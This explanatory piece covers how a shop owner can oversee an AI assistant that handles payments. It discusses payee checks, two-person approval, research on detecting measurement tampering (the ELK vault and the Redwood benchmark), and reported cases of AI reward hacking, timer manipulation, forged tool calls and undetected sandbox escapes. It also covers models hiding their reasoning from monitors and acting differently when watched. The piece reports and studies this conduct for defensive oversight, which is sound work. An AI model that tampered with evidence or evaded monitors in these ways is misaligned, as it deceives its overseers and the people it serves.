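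### Checking the name on the account

Banks in some countries now check whether the name the payer enters matches the name on the receiving account. The British version, Confirmation of Payee, started in 2019. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator says it has extended the service to over 99% of firms that use Faster Payments, the country's system for near-instant transfers.

In the EU, banks have had to offer a similar service, *Verification of Payee*, at no extra cost since 9 October 2025. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that when someone starts a transfer in euros, their bank asks the payee's bank whether the name matches the account. The payee's bank can report a match, a near match or no match, or say that it can't check. If the name nearly matches, the payer sees the name on the account. Rules that EU lawmakers agreed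 on in late 2025 would widen the service and may make payment firms cover fraud losses when the check fails, according to the law firm Linklaters.

The answer comes from the payee's bank, which the sender of a forged email doesn't control. If the email gives the supplier's name with a thief's account number, the check should flag the mismatch before the payer sends the money.

How much fraud name-checking prevents is less clear. Vixio, a trade publication, reports that the UK regulator's early review found fewer misdirected payments and a smaller rise in *authorised push payment* scams, in which the victim sends the money. The regulator concluded that name-checking would not be enough on its own.

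Later figures are easy to misread. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that losses to these scams over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, but the fall followed an October 2024 rule on reimbursing victims, and the evaluation appears not to have covered Confirmation of Payee. RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee*, which draws on the banking technology firm Tietoevry Banking, credits name-checking with cutting "all-cause fraud" in the Netherlands by 81%. That is hard to believe, since many kinds of fraud don't involve a mistaken payee name. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, processed 57.4 million checks in the EU scheme's first five months, but that count doesn't show how much fraud the checks prevented.

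The check also depends on who supplies the name. A forged email might say that the supplier now collects its money through another company. If the assistant enters that company's name and the thief's account is in that name, the bank will report a match. If the assistant starts the payment, any warning goes to the assistant, which might dismiss it or fail to mention it. The shop owner pays in dollars, which the EU service wouldn't cover, so she still needs to ring the supplier.

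### Two-person control

Two-person control is much older than online banking. Many medieval English parishes kept their valuables in a chest with three locks, and the priest and two churchwardens each held the key to one lock. Banks later split vault combinations between employees. During the Cold War, the US military required two people for work with nuclear weapons. In its missile launch centres, the key switches were too far apart for one officer to turn both at the same time.

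For payments, one person prepares the transfer and another approves it. Ideally the bank enforces this by refusing to let the same login do both. This is similar to the rule that the bookkeeper shouldn't also fetch the bank statement, but it works before the money moves. An office rule that the bank doesn't enforce is weaker, because anyone with both passwords can complete a payment alone. SWIFT warned its customers in 2016 of a similar problem in attacks on banks around the time of the Bangladesh theft, where the thieves had obtained valid credentials of staff who could create and approve messages.

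There doesn't seem to be a good measurement of how much payment fraud two-person approval prevents. The closest item in the treasury survey is senior sign-off, which 52% of users rated very effective, but that is again an opinion. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Many hospitals have two nurses check risky drugs before giving them, but researchers have not clearly established that this reduces errors.

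Two-person approval has well-known weaknesses. The two people can collude, although a thief who needs an accomplice takes a bigger risk of exposure. The second person can also get into the habit of clicking "approve" without looking, which a later section discusses.

Even careful approvers can miss a fraud if they look at the wrong evidence. Another survey respondent said a scammer took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "in the normal way with all approval steps". The scammer also asked to change the supplier's bank details, and someone entered the change before the treasury department could confirm it. A call to the supplier could have helped, but more approvals of the same invoice probably would not have.

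Approvers can share a misunderstanding too. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but mistakenly sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. Its procedure required three people to approve the payment. All three believed that changing one setting in the software would keep the loan principal inside the bank, when they needed to change three. Seeing the payment screen didn't change their belief, so the third approver didn't catch the error.

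### Two approvers who read the same summary

An AI assistant makes this kind of shared error more likely. Suppose the shop owner has a business partner, and both must approve every payment. The assistant sends them the same line: "Supplier invoice, $6,200, due today, matches the order." It doesn't mention that the account number is new, which would have stopped them, so both can read the line carefully and still approve the payment.

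An invented example illustrates how much a second approver adds. Of 100 wrong payments, the assistant's summary leaves out the problem in 60, so anyone who reads only the summary will approve all 60. The summary shows the problem in the other 40, and each approver independently misses one in five of those. By contrast, a second approver who checks the original invoices and the bank's records, and rings suppliers about new accounts, misses one in five of all the wrong payments.

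| Approval | Calculation | Wrong payments that go through |
|---|---|---|
| One approver, reading the summary | 60 + 40 × 0.2 | 68 |
| Two approvers, both reading the summary | 60 + 40 × 0.2 × 0.2 | About 62 |
| Two approvers, one of whom checks the sources | 60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.2 × 0.2 | About 14 |

A second approver who reads the same summary as the first stops only about six more wrong payments, compared with about 54 for one who has separate evidence. The same common-cause problem limits panels of AI models, but here the approvers are human and their shared error comes from the summary.

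The same applies to an owner with no partner. If the assistant prepares the payment and she approves it after reading only the assistant's description, the process formally involves two parties, but nearly all the information comes from the assistant.

### Using both controls in the shop

To use two-person control, the owner needs her bank to enforce the split between preparing and releasing payments. Many business accounts allow users to have different permissions. The assistant's login should be able to prepare payments but not release them, add payees or change permissions. The owner then releases each payment in the bank's app on her own phone, which the assistant can't operate. If her bank doesn't offer this, she can give the assistant read-only access and make the payments herself.

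She also needs to learn when to make a callback, and here the assistant can get in the way before she picks up the phone. If it reads the forged email, accepts the new account and mentions only a $6,200 invoice, she has no reason to ring anyone. The prompt should therefore come from the bank. If the bank requires her approval for every new or changed payee, its app will show her that the account is new, whatever the assistant said. (How an assistant's own approval screens should present such facts is a matter for a later section.)

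After that, the assistant can still interfere with the callback at several points, even by accident:

| What the assistant does | What can go wrong | How the owner restores the check |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the contact list | It may have copied the thief's phone number from the email | Keep a paper list of suppliers' numbers from contracts and old invoices |
| Places the call | She can't tell whom it reached, or whether it rang at all | Dial the number herself on her own phone |
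| Summarises the reply | "Supplier confirmed" may leave out what the supplier said | Speak to the supplier and write down the account number |
| Enters the details after the call | It may use the account number from the forged email anyway | Compare her note with the full account number in the bank's app |

The summary is the easiest of these to overlook, because it can be wrong even when the assistant rang the right number and reached the right person. Suppose the supplier's clerk says, "Yes, we changed banks last spring." If the assistant has the forged email in mind, it may report that the supplier confirmed the change. But the clerk meant an earlier change, already in the shop's records, and nobody has confirmed the thief's account number. If the owner hears the clerk read out the supplier's account number, she can tell that it doesn't match the one in the email.

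An AI assistant can still save work for the person who pays a shop's invoices by finding old invoices, pointing out changed account numbers, and preparing payments. She doesn't need to call about every invoice. If she confirmed the supplier's account last year and the bank's app shows the same account today, a call about bank details would add little. She should also look at the original invoice before releasing a payment, because confirming the account doesn't show that the shop owes the money.

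The supplier might have an AI answering its phone too. If that AI looks up bank details in the mailbox the thief has taken over, it could read the thief's account number back to her even though she called the supplier's real phone line. When she is told that the account has changed, she should ask to speak to a person in the accounts department, who can check the number against the supplier's own bank statement.

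## Can tampering be detected from the measurements and the AI itself?

The shop owner can be fooled even if she checks several sources. Suppose the assistant's report, a saved bank statement and the page in her browser all show $18,400. An assistant that can affect all three could make them match on a false balance. This is *measurement tampering*, which means manipulating several measurements so that they indicate a good outcome that did not happen. Researchers have tried to detect it from patterns in the measurements and from the internal activity of AI models, with mixed results.

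Tampering is different from honest error. If a shopping site confirms a return but doesn't save it, an agent that reports the return as complete is wrong but hasn't tampered with anything.

Tampering also differs from exploiting a single poor measure. Suppose the owner judges her assistant by how few unread messages are left, and it marks every message as read. The count of zero is accurate, but it no longer shows whether anyone has dealt with the mail. The assistant would be tampering if it made the counter show zero while ninety messages were still unread, and changed the mail log to match.

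This second distinction is less sharp. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) treats tampering as a special case of *specification gaming*, in which an AI does well on a measure without achieving what the measure is supposed to track. For example, a programming model rewarded for passing tests might alter the tests so that they always pass.

### The diamond in the vault

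The research grew out of a problem that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described in its first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published in December 2021. The report's main example is a vault.

An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the owners watch the diamond through a camera. Before the AI carries out a plan, a prediction model forecasts what the camera will show, and the owners pick a plan whose forecast shows the diamond in its place. But a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and hangs a photograph of it in front of the lens gives the same forecast as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

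The prediction model probably has to compute what happens to the diamond and the camera to forecast the picture accurately. If so, the model contains the information the owners need, even though the picture doesn't show it. In a passage quoted on a forum page about *eliciting latent knowledge*, the report says such a model "knows" about the tampering. ARC uses the term "eliciting latent knowledge" to mean getting the model to report such facts.

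Training the model to answer the question "is the diamond still there?" doesn't ensure that it will report the truth, because the owners can reward correct answers only in cases where they can tell what happened. In those cases, a model that reports the truth gives the same answers as a model that reports what a person watching the camera would believe, so training can't distinguish between them. The two models give different answers only when the owners can't tell what happened, which is when they need help. ARC describes the core difficulty as translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

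### How the Redwood benchmark works

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, turned a narrower version of this problem into a test that researchers can score. In their blog post about the work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, they guess that tampering is the most important and tractable kind of latent knowledge problem.

Each case in the benchmark has

- x, a text describing actions and observations,
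- m₁ to mₖ, the measurements, each of which is 1 if it indicates a good outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and
- y, the *ground truth*, which is 1 if the good outcome really happened and 0 if it didn't.

The cases come in two sets. In the *trusted set*, people understand the situation well enough to rule out tampering, so every measurement equals y. In the *untrusted set*, some measurements may be false, and nobody knows which. For example, a developer might first train an AI to imitate human work, which people can follow, and then train it further by rewarding good results. After that further training, the AI's actions may be harder to understand.

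A case in which all the measurements are 1 is a *real positive* if y is 1 and a *fake positive* if y is 0. The detector has to learn to tell these apart without seeing y for any untrusted case. The measure of its performance is AUROC, here the probability that it scores a random real positive higher than a random fake one.

The researchers kept the true labels for grading and for training a comparison probe, which shows how well a detector could do if someone knew the truth.

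The benchmark has four datasets:

| Dataset | Input | Measurements | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a "protector" and a "robber" change the contents of a list | Whether the list's contents have a diamond's shine, a diamond's hardness, and the word "Diamond" in their description | Whether the diamond is still in the list |
| Generated stories | A story about an AI's plan to earn money | What an auditor finds in three checks | Whether the money is in the bank |
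| Text properties | A text and a list of rules for rewriting it | Whether the rewritten text has positive emotions, predictions and film references | Whether the last rule's condition applied to the original text |
| Function correctness | A program and its tests | Whether it passes each test | Whether the program is correct |

In the vault dataset, a fake positive might be a program in which the robber removes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains, while other code makes the shine and description come out right. The programs combine 105 handwritten action templates, and the trusted set uses only the 29 that never lead to tampering. The dataset has eight versions, each with 25,000 training cases.

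The last two datasets use the term "tampering" loosely. In the text dataset, a fake positive arises when other rules happen to add the same features. In the programming dataset, a fake positive is a faulty program that passes all its tests, even though nobody has altered the tests.

### Three checks on a bank balance

The generated stories are the closest to the shop owner's situation. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote stories in which an AI must earn a certain profit by a deadline and deposit it in a company bank account. Each story describes the AI's plan and ends before the plan is carried out. Roger and colleagues then asked GPT-4 what an auditor would find in three checks:

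1. The auditor looks up the balance on the bank's website.
2. The auditor calls the bank and asks for the balance.
3. The auditor examines the transactions behind the profit and contacts some of the customers or trading partners involved.

A check counts as positive only if the auditor finds that the AI met its target and sees no clear sign of interference. The researchers established the ground truth by asking GPT-4 whether the account really contains the money.

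In some stories the AI plans to deceive the auditor instead of trying to earn the money. In one, it builds a copy of the bank's website and sends the auditor a false notice that the bank's address has changed. It also invents transactions and fake businesses, with synthetic voices to answer if the auditor calls. In other stories it plans to interfere with the call to the bank. If the whole plan works, all three checks come out positive even though the account is empty.

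The AI in the story can influence all three of these checks, even though they look independent and are roughly what a careful owner would do. It chose the web address, can affect the phone call, and supplied the names of the people to contact. Wasendorf had similar control over the checks on his brokerage's bank account, using a post office box instead of a fake website.

The researchers made it hard for a detector to succeed by looking for suspicious words. In many of the untrusted stories, the AI really earns the money, but by hacking or forgery, so crime in the plan doesn't show that the auditor is being deceived. In others, outside hackers try to make the auditor think that the AI has failed. The trusted stories are all in very simple English, so they are a poor guide to the rest. Of the 3,825 training stories, 11% are trusted, 16% are real positives and 13% are fake positives.

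### Why tampering might leave traces

Roger and colleagues give two reasons to think that real and fake positives differ inside a model that predicts the measurements.

Tampering can fail partway. If an AI guarding a diamond in a vault falsifies the picture from one of two cameras but not the other, the pictures will contradict each other. When an honest attempt to protect the diamond fails, both cameras usually show an empty vault. Contradictory measurements are therefore examples of tampering that a detector can learn from.

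Measurements can also agree for different reasons. They may all be positive because the diamond is in the vault, or because someone has used several separate tricks to tamper with them. A model that predicts the measurements accurately may have to distinguish these cases, and its internal activity might then show which one applies.

Roger and colleagues call both ideas speculative. They also point out that, with the first, a detector might confuse an AI that protects the measurements with one that corrupts them. If an AI stops outsiders from falsifying the measurements, a failure to stop them could also have left contradictory measurements.

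### The detection methods

All the methods use a language model that predicts measurements from the text. Write a for the combined measurement:

a = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

The value a is 1 only if every measurement is positive. In the trusted set, a always equals y. In a fake positive, a is 1 but y is 0.

The simplest approach is to train the model only on trusted cases, to predict whether the measurements are positive (a). Since a equals the actual outcome (y) in those cases, the model might learn to recognise the outcome. But it might instead learn to recognise positive measurements, which would work just as well on the trusted set. A second simple baseline trains the model to predict the measurements on all the cases, in the hope that it will be less confident about fake positives because they are more unusual.

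Most of the other methods start from a model that has already learned to predict the measurements on all the cases. They then train a probe, the small classifier described earlier that reads a model's internal activity. One version trains the probe to predict a on the trusted cases.

*Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to distinguish trusted cases from contradictory ones, which are untrusted cases where some measurements are positive and others negative. The probe never trains on cases where the tampering fully succeeded, so the method relies on successful tampering resembling failed tampering inside the model closely enough for the probe to recognise it.

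*Dirtiness probing* compares positive cases from the trusted set with positive cases from the untrusted set. Some of the untrusted positives are real, so the labels don't directly indicate tampering. The method relies on fake positives differing more from the trusted cases than real ones do, so that the probe is more confident about the fakes.

*Probing after concept erasure* tries to make the model's activity uninformative about a before training the probe. Let e be the list of numbers that represents the model's activity for one case. The method finds the average e for untrusted cases where a is 1, subtracts the average for untrusted cases where a is 0, and scales the difference to length 1. Call the result n. It then replaces each e with

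e′ = e − (e·n)n

where e·n measures how far e points in the direction of n. This removes the part of the activity that most simply reveals whether all the measurements are positive. The probe then learns to predict a on the trusted cases from what is left, which ideally includes information about the true outcome.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model itself. The model learns to predict each separate measurement on all the cases, but it learns to predict the overall verdict, *a*, only on trusted cases and on untrusted cases where *a* is 0. It therefore never learns to give a fake positive a good overall verdict, and Roger and colleagues hoped that its verdict would depend on the true outcome instead.

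### How well they work

The results vary greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Best method | Compared with a probe trained on the truth | Simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Probing for evidence of tampering | Disputed (see below) | Worse than four other methods |
| Generated stories | Probing for evidence of tampering | Far behind, since that probe is almost perfect | Fail, or rank real and fake the wrong way round |
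| Text properties | Probing for evidence of tampering | Clearly behind | Worse |
| Function correctness | A simple baseline | Far behind | Better than the newer methods |

On the vault dataset, probing for evidence of tampering reached an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. In one place the paper describes four methods as close to the probe trained on the truth, but elsewhere it says none of them comes close. The blog post gives the more cautious assessment for the datasets as a whole.

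Separating real from fake requires a threshold, which an AUROC doesn't provide. On the vault data, the researchers could choose one without knowing the truth because the scores formed two clusters. They aimed to let through 5% of the fake positives, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. They expect choosing a threshold to be harder on real data, where there may be more than two clusters.

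The most worrying result came from the stories. Some detectors trained on the trusted stories had AUROCs well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate fake successes as more genuine than real ones. Roger and colleagues attribute this to some feature that separates real from fake in the opposite direction from what the trusted stories suggest, but they don't identify it. An auditor would do better to reverse such a detector's verdicts, but couldn't know this without the true labels.

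The best method, probing for evidence of tampering, is also fragile. It solved the task almost completely on an easier version of the stories, but failed when the researchers added a line to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe had probably learned to detect whether the auditor would notice something, which doesn't help when the tampering succeeds and the auditor notices nothing. Retraining the whole model worked much better here than adding a probe to a model that already predicted the measurements, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 for some versions.

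On the programming dataset, the model had trouble even predicting which tests a program would pass, so a probe may have had little useful information to find.

### Would this work on a real AI?

When the researchers replaced the keywords and symbols in the vault programs' language with arbitrary letters, the detectors did about as well as before. This suggests that the models were mostly finding statistical patterns in the programs rather than following the code as a programmer would. Because the vault programs are artificial, such patterns might not exist in an AI's real work.

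More importantly, the cases in these experiments were fixed in advance, so no AI was trying to evade the detector. An AI that earned rewards for good measurements, and lost them when a detector raised an alarm, might learn forms of tampering that the detector misses. It would also have a reason to avoid partial tampering, because contradictory measurements look bad. There would then be too few examples of partial tampering to train the method that probes for evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write such examples, or that developers could train a model to produce them in a safe environment.

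Even a perfect tampering detector would cover only what somebody measures. The researchers use the example of an AI that runs a power plant. Good measurements can show whether it is generating electricity or merely buying it from elsewhere and hacking the meters. A reader of the blog post objected that the AI could do harm far from anything the plant's instruments record. The researchers replied that they had in mind failures that build up through many small actions, which should leave measurable effects near the plant before they spread. They agreed that an AI able to escape in a few actions would be a different problem.

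They also accept that some work has no quick, concrete result to measure. The shop's bank balance can be checked quickly, but advice about whether to open a second shop may not prove right or wrong for years.

### Later methods

Few later studies seem to have used the Redwood datasets. One that did, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a well-known problem in machine learning. If every husky in the training photographs is standing in snow, a classifier may learn to recognise snow instead of huskies. The trusted set has the same flaw, because good outcomes and positive measurements always occur together in it.

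A method called ACE trains several classifiers at once, which must all fit the trusted cases but confidently disagree on some of the unlabelled ones. With two classifiers, one might track the measurements and the other the truth. Someone then needs only a few labelled cases to find out which is which.

Daniels and colleagues report that ACE was competitive on the Redwood benchmark even though it didn't use the measurements from untrusted cases, which most earlier methods need. But the user has to assume a minimum rate at which the classifiers should disagree. In tests on other image and text datasets, a version that assumed a rate of at least 50% did poorly when the true rate was lower. Someone looking for rare tampering could easily assume too high a rate. Even a few labels may be hard to get, since the untrusted cases are by definition ones that people can't judge.

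A related method, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, learns what a model's internal activity looks like in normal cases and flags activity that looks different. The non-profit lab EleutherAI tested it on "quirky" models, which it had trained to answer accurately when the question mentioned Alice and to use an unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. The lab trained the detector only on easy Alice questions, then tested whether it could pick out the Bob answers among hard questions.

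In the original version, a detector could succeed by detecting the name "Bob", and the average AUROC was 0.95. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a harder version with many names. The best detector that scored each case as it arrived averaged 0.87. It used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a case lies from the average normal case, adjusted for how much normal cases vary. A detector that first processed the whole batch of test cases, without labels, averaged 0.94.

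These averages include most of the datasets, where the detectors were nearly perfect, and a few where they were unreliable, including questions about science and about the sentiment of a text. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a large variety of detectors and similarly found that some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They think the technique may be useful when the stakes are low, but that it needs to improve before anyone relies on it when the stakes are higher.

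### Do trained models tamper?

The Redwood researchers wrote their examples of tampering by hand or had GPT-4 invent them. Since then, evaluators have seen related behaviour in models that nobody asked to cheat. Most reports call it *reward hacking*, a broader term for getting a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the measure of success.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, distinguishes several kinds of reward hacking. A model can exploit flaws in a learned scoring system, produce work that passes only the tests the model can see, neglect qualities that nobody measures, or interfere with the test environment. Only the last is close to tampering. The survey cites an example from the independent evaluator METR, in which a model manipulated the timer that measured its performance.

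Other models look for an existing answer instead of working one out. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading coding models hard problems in an environment where they could not find the answer. Nearly every model tried to find it anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that they learned to do this during training, in environments where the answer was available. A copied answer can be correct and the tests can be accurate, so this isn't measurement tampering, but the test result would still mislead anyone who took it as a measure of the model's skill.

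Such habits may lead to other bad behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Mia Taylor and colleagues in which training models on harmless reward hacks led to new kinds of reward hacking, and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a more extreme case. It had misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the incident caused no damage. It also says its general figures for cheating are lower bounds, because the cheating monitor may miss some cases.

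The clearest example of false measurements is the Hugging Face break-in mentioned earlier, where some agents' transcripts showed signs of forged tool calls. Someone who compared an agent's final report with a forged transcript might find no discrepancy.

These cases don't show how often ordinary assistants interfere with evidence, because the evaluators chose hard or impossible tasks and most of the cases involve programming or hacking. They do show that models can interfere with the evidence about their own work without being told to, which in 2023 was mostly a prediction.

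### Are AI systems getting harder to monitor?

If detectors that read a model's internal activity are unreliable, developers can still watch what the model does and writes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, which often includes its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while it reasons. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI review another's actions and reasoning.

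AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) used 25 expert interviews to examine whether this oversight would get harder. By December, AISI had test results. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

One such property is a model's need to write down its reasoning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes how AISI measured this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing can also leave more out of the text that a monitor reads.

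AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The result shows what models can do when explicitly instructed, not how often they leave content out in normal use.

In another experiment, researchers had models try to escape a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. In the version with the weakest protections, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Including those, it escaped without raising an alarm in about 16% of runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

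The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. It also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

### What the shop owner can use

The shop owner can't use the probes, because she sees only what her assistant writes, and its internal activity stays on the provider's computers. If she ran an open-weight model on her own machine, she could read its activity but would still need a large collection of cases with recorded measurements to train a detector. In practice, only AI developers and specialist researchers can do this.

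She can choose her measurements, however. As with two checkers, several measurements together can't let through more wrong balances than the best of them would alone. In the earlier example, the bank's app agreed with a wrong balance only 1% of the time. If the app is one of her checks, at most 1% of wrong balances can pass all of them, even if the assistant falsifies all the others. This limit no longer holds if the assistant can also control what the app displays.

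The auditor in the stories could have applied this by typing in the bank's web address from an old paper statement. That check would have been more useful than all three that the AI had prepared for.

The owner can also use the idea that failed tampering leaves contradictions. Suppose the report and the saved statement both show $18,400 but the bank's app shows $12,200. She shouldn't count the two higher figures as independent evidence, because both reached her through the assistant. The mismatch could have an innocent cause, but if the bank's list of transactions doesn't explain the $6,200 difference, she should also recheck the other figures the assistant gave her that month, because whatever made the $18,400 figure wrong may have affected them too.

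## How much checking is enough, and will people do it?

The shop owner can check any figure in the bank's app, but her assistant handles hundreds of payments, messages and ledger entries a month. If she checked them all, she would be redoing its work. She has to choose a few to check, and keep checking even after months in which nothing has gone wrong.

### What a spot check finds

Suppose this month's ledger has 200 entries and four of them are false. The owner picks ten at random and compares each with the bank's record or the original invoice. The chance that she picks only true entries is

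(196/200) × (195/199) × … × (187/191) ≈ 0.81

so she has about a 19% chance of finding at least one false entry. To raise this to 95%, she would have to check 105 entries, more than half the ledger. The table gives her chance of finding at least one false entry in other cases.

| Entries checked | If 1 of 200 is false | If 4 are false | If 20 are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 19% | 66% |
| 20 | 10% | 35% | 89% |
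| 50 | 25% | 69% | Over 99% |
| 105 | 53% | 95% | Over 99% |

Spot checks usually reveal an assistant that is careless throughout, but they often miss a few isolated errors. If 50 of the 200 entries were false, ten checks would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If each month's ledger had only four false entries, she would have to check ten entries a month for 15 months to have a 95% chance of finding one.

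Reconciling the totals takes much less work, and it reveals one false entry as reliably as twenty, as long as the entry changes the balance and no other error offsets it. So she can compare the totals first, then spot-check only what doesn't affect them, such as who received a payment or what a customer's email said.

The list she picks from also affects which errors she can find. If she samples the assistant's report, she can find false entries but not missing ones. To find omissions, she has to pick transactions in the bank's app, or messages in the inbox, and look for them in the report. Auditors sample in both directions for this reason.

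### Which items to check every time

Random sampling gives a $40 stationery order the same attention as a $6,200 invoice, which makes little sense when the possible losses are so different. A check is worth making if

p × L × s > c

where

- p is the chance that the item is wrong,
- L is the loss if it is wrong,
- s is the share of that loss the check would save, and
- c is what the check costs.

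Suppose 2% of requests to pay a new account are fraudulent, and calling the supplier first would prevent 90% of the loss (these numbers are also invented). The call is then worth 0.02 × $6,200 × 0.9, or about $112, for the $6,200 invoice, which is far more than ten minutes of her time, but only 72 cents for the stationery order.

Whether she can reverse an action affects s. She may recover little of a wire transfer once it has gone, so a call the next day is worth much less than one beforehand. She can't unsend an email to a customer, so she should read the important ones as drafts. If she paid by card, she could dispute the charge weeks later, so the check can wait.

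A few payments often account for most of the money. If ten of the month's 200 payments make up 70% of the spending, she can check all ten and sample the rest. Auditors have a more formal method called *monetary unit sampling*, which samples dollars instead of payments, so a $6,000 payment is about 150 times as likely to be selected as a $40 one. She shouldn't ignore the small payments, though, because a thief who knew her threshold could stay under it.

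### How often to look

An error that repeats, such as a duplicate subscription or a thief making small withdrawals, costs more the longer it runs. Suppose such faults start at random times, λ of them per day on average, and each costs d dollars a day until she finds it. If she looks every T days, a fault runs for T/2 days on average. Her checks and the faults together cost

c/T + λ·d·T/2

per day, and this is lowest when

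T = √(2c/(λ·d))

If checking the bank's app costs her $2 of time, a fault starts once every 200 days, and each day a fault goes unnoticed costs $50, the best interval between checks is √(4/0.25), or four days. She doesn't know the real numbers, but the square root reduces the effect of a wrong guess. If faults were four times as common, the best interval would only halve, to two days.

Checking a bank account several times a day may gain someone nothing. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), for example, some accounts' online balances may show activity only up to the close of the previous business day. Legal deadlines limit how long they can safely wait between checks, because a problem discovered after a deadline can cost them more.

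### Why checks should be unpredictable

If the owner checks every Friday morning, a thief who has been reading her inbox can act on Friday afternoon and have almost a week before she looks again. If she picks one of the five working days at random each week, the thief can't choose a safe day.

Game theorists study such problems as *inspection games*. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, analysed an early one in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). In his game, an inspector has fewer inspections than the other side has opportunities to break a treaty. If the inspector followed a known schedule, the other side could cheat between visits, so the inspector has to choose at random when to inspect.

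A simpler version shows how much checking is enough. Suppose a human bookkeeper could steal $300 on any day the owner doesn't check, but would lose $2,700 in wages if she caught the theft. If she checks with probability q, stealing gains the bookkeeper on average

(1 − q) × 300 − q × 2,700

dollars. This is zero when q is 10%, so if she checks at random slightly more often than one day in ten, stealing doesn't pay.

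But then she has no reason to check. If a check costs her $3 and would save $300, it pays for itself only if the bookkeeper steals on more than 1% of days. When neither can commit to a plan, the game settles with her checking 10% of the time and the bookkeeper stealing 1% of the time. A cheaper check would reduce the stealing, whereas a harsher penalty would only let her check less often.

The owner can do better by committing to a rate of checking. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can gain by announcing a rate of inspection and keeping to it. She could decide how often to check, keep the days secret, and not cut back after a run of clean results. The assistant shouldn't keep the schedule, so she could roll a die each morning and open the bank's app whenever it lands on one.

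These models assume an opponent who weighs the odds of being caught. An assistant that misreads a balance isn't weighing those odds, so the threat of a check won't prevent the mistake, and she has to find it. But the thief may well adapt to her routine, and so may an AI system that behaves differently when someone is watching.

### Which reports deserve the most doubt

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) deals with the related question of when to pay to find out the truth. One person has an income that nobody else can see and has agreed to share it with a partner, who can learn the true figure only by paying for an audit.

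When the partner doesn't audit, the payment can't depend on the report. If it did, the first person would always report whichever unaudited figure led to the smallest payment. The best contract therefore sets a fixed payment with no audit when income is high, and requires an audit when the first person reports an income too low to make that payment. This holds when the report alone determines whether the partner audits. Townsend also gave an example in which random audits did better. An ordinary business loan resembles this contract, since the lender doesn't inspect the books as long as the borrower pays, and bankruptcy serves as the audit.

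The shop owner can focus her checks on reports that someone could gain by making falsely. A dishonest employee, for example, could gain by saying "the customer never paid." For an AI agent, such reports are most likely to be claims of success, if Smyth and colleagues are right that training rewards them. If the assistant says "I couldn't open the statement," the owner needs to fix the problem but has little reason to doubt the report. "All invoices paid" is more worth checking. Most of the assistant's reports will be claims of success, so she still needs to sample them.

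### Do people check?

People often don't check a source, even when it is one click away. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a search page had an AI summary, people clicked a source in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Many searches are trivial, so not opening the source is often reasonable, but 1% is still very low.

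A 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 66% of employees who used AI had relied on its output at work without evaluating its accuracy. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show how often they did this.

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for people's tendency to accept an automated system's output and make less use of other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it, even though both groups had the same accurate gauges.

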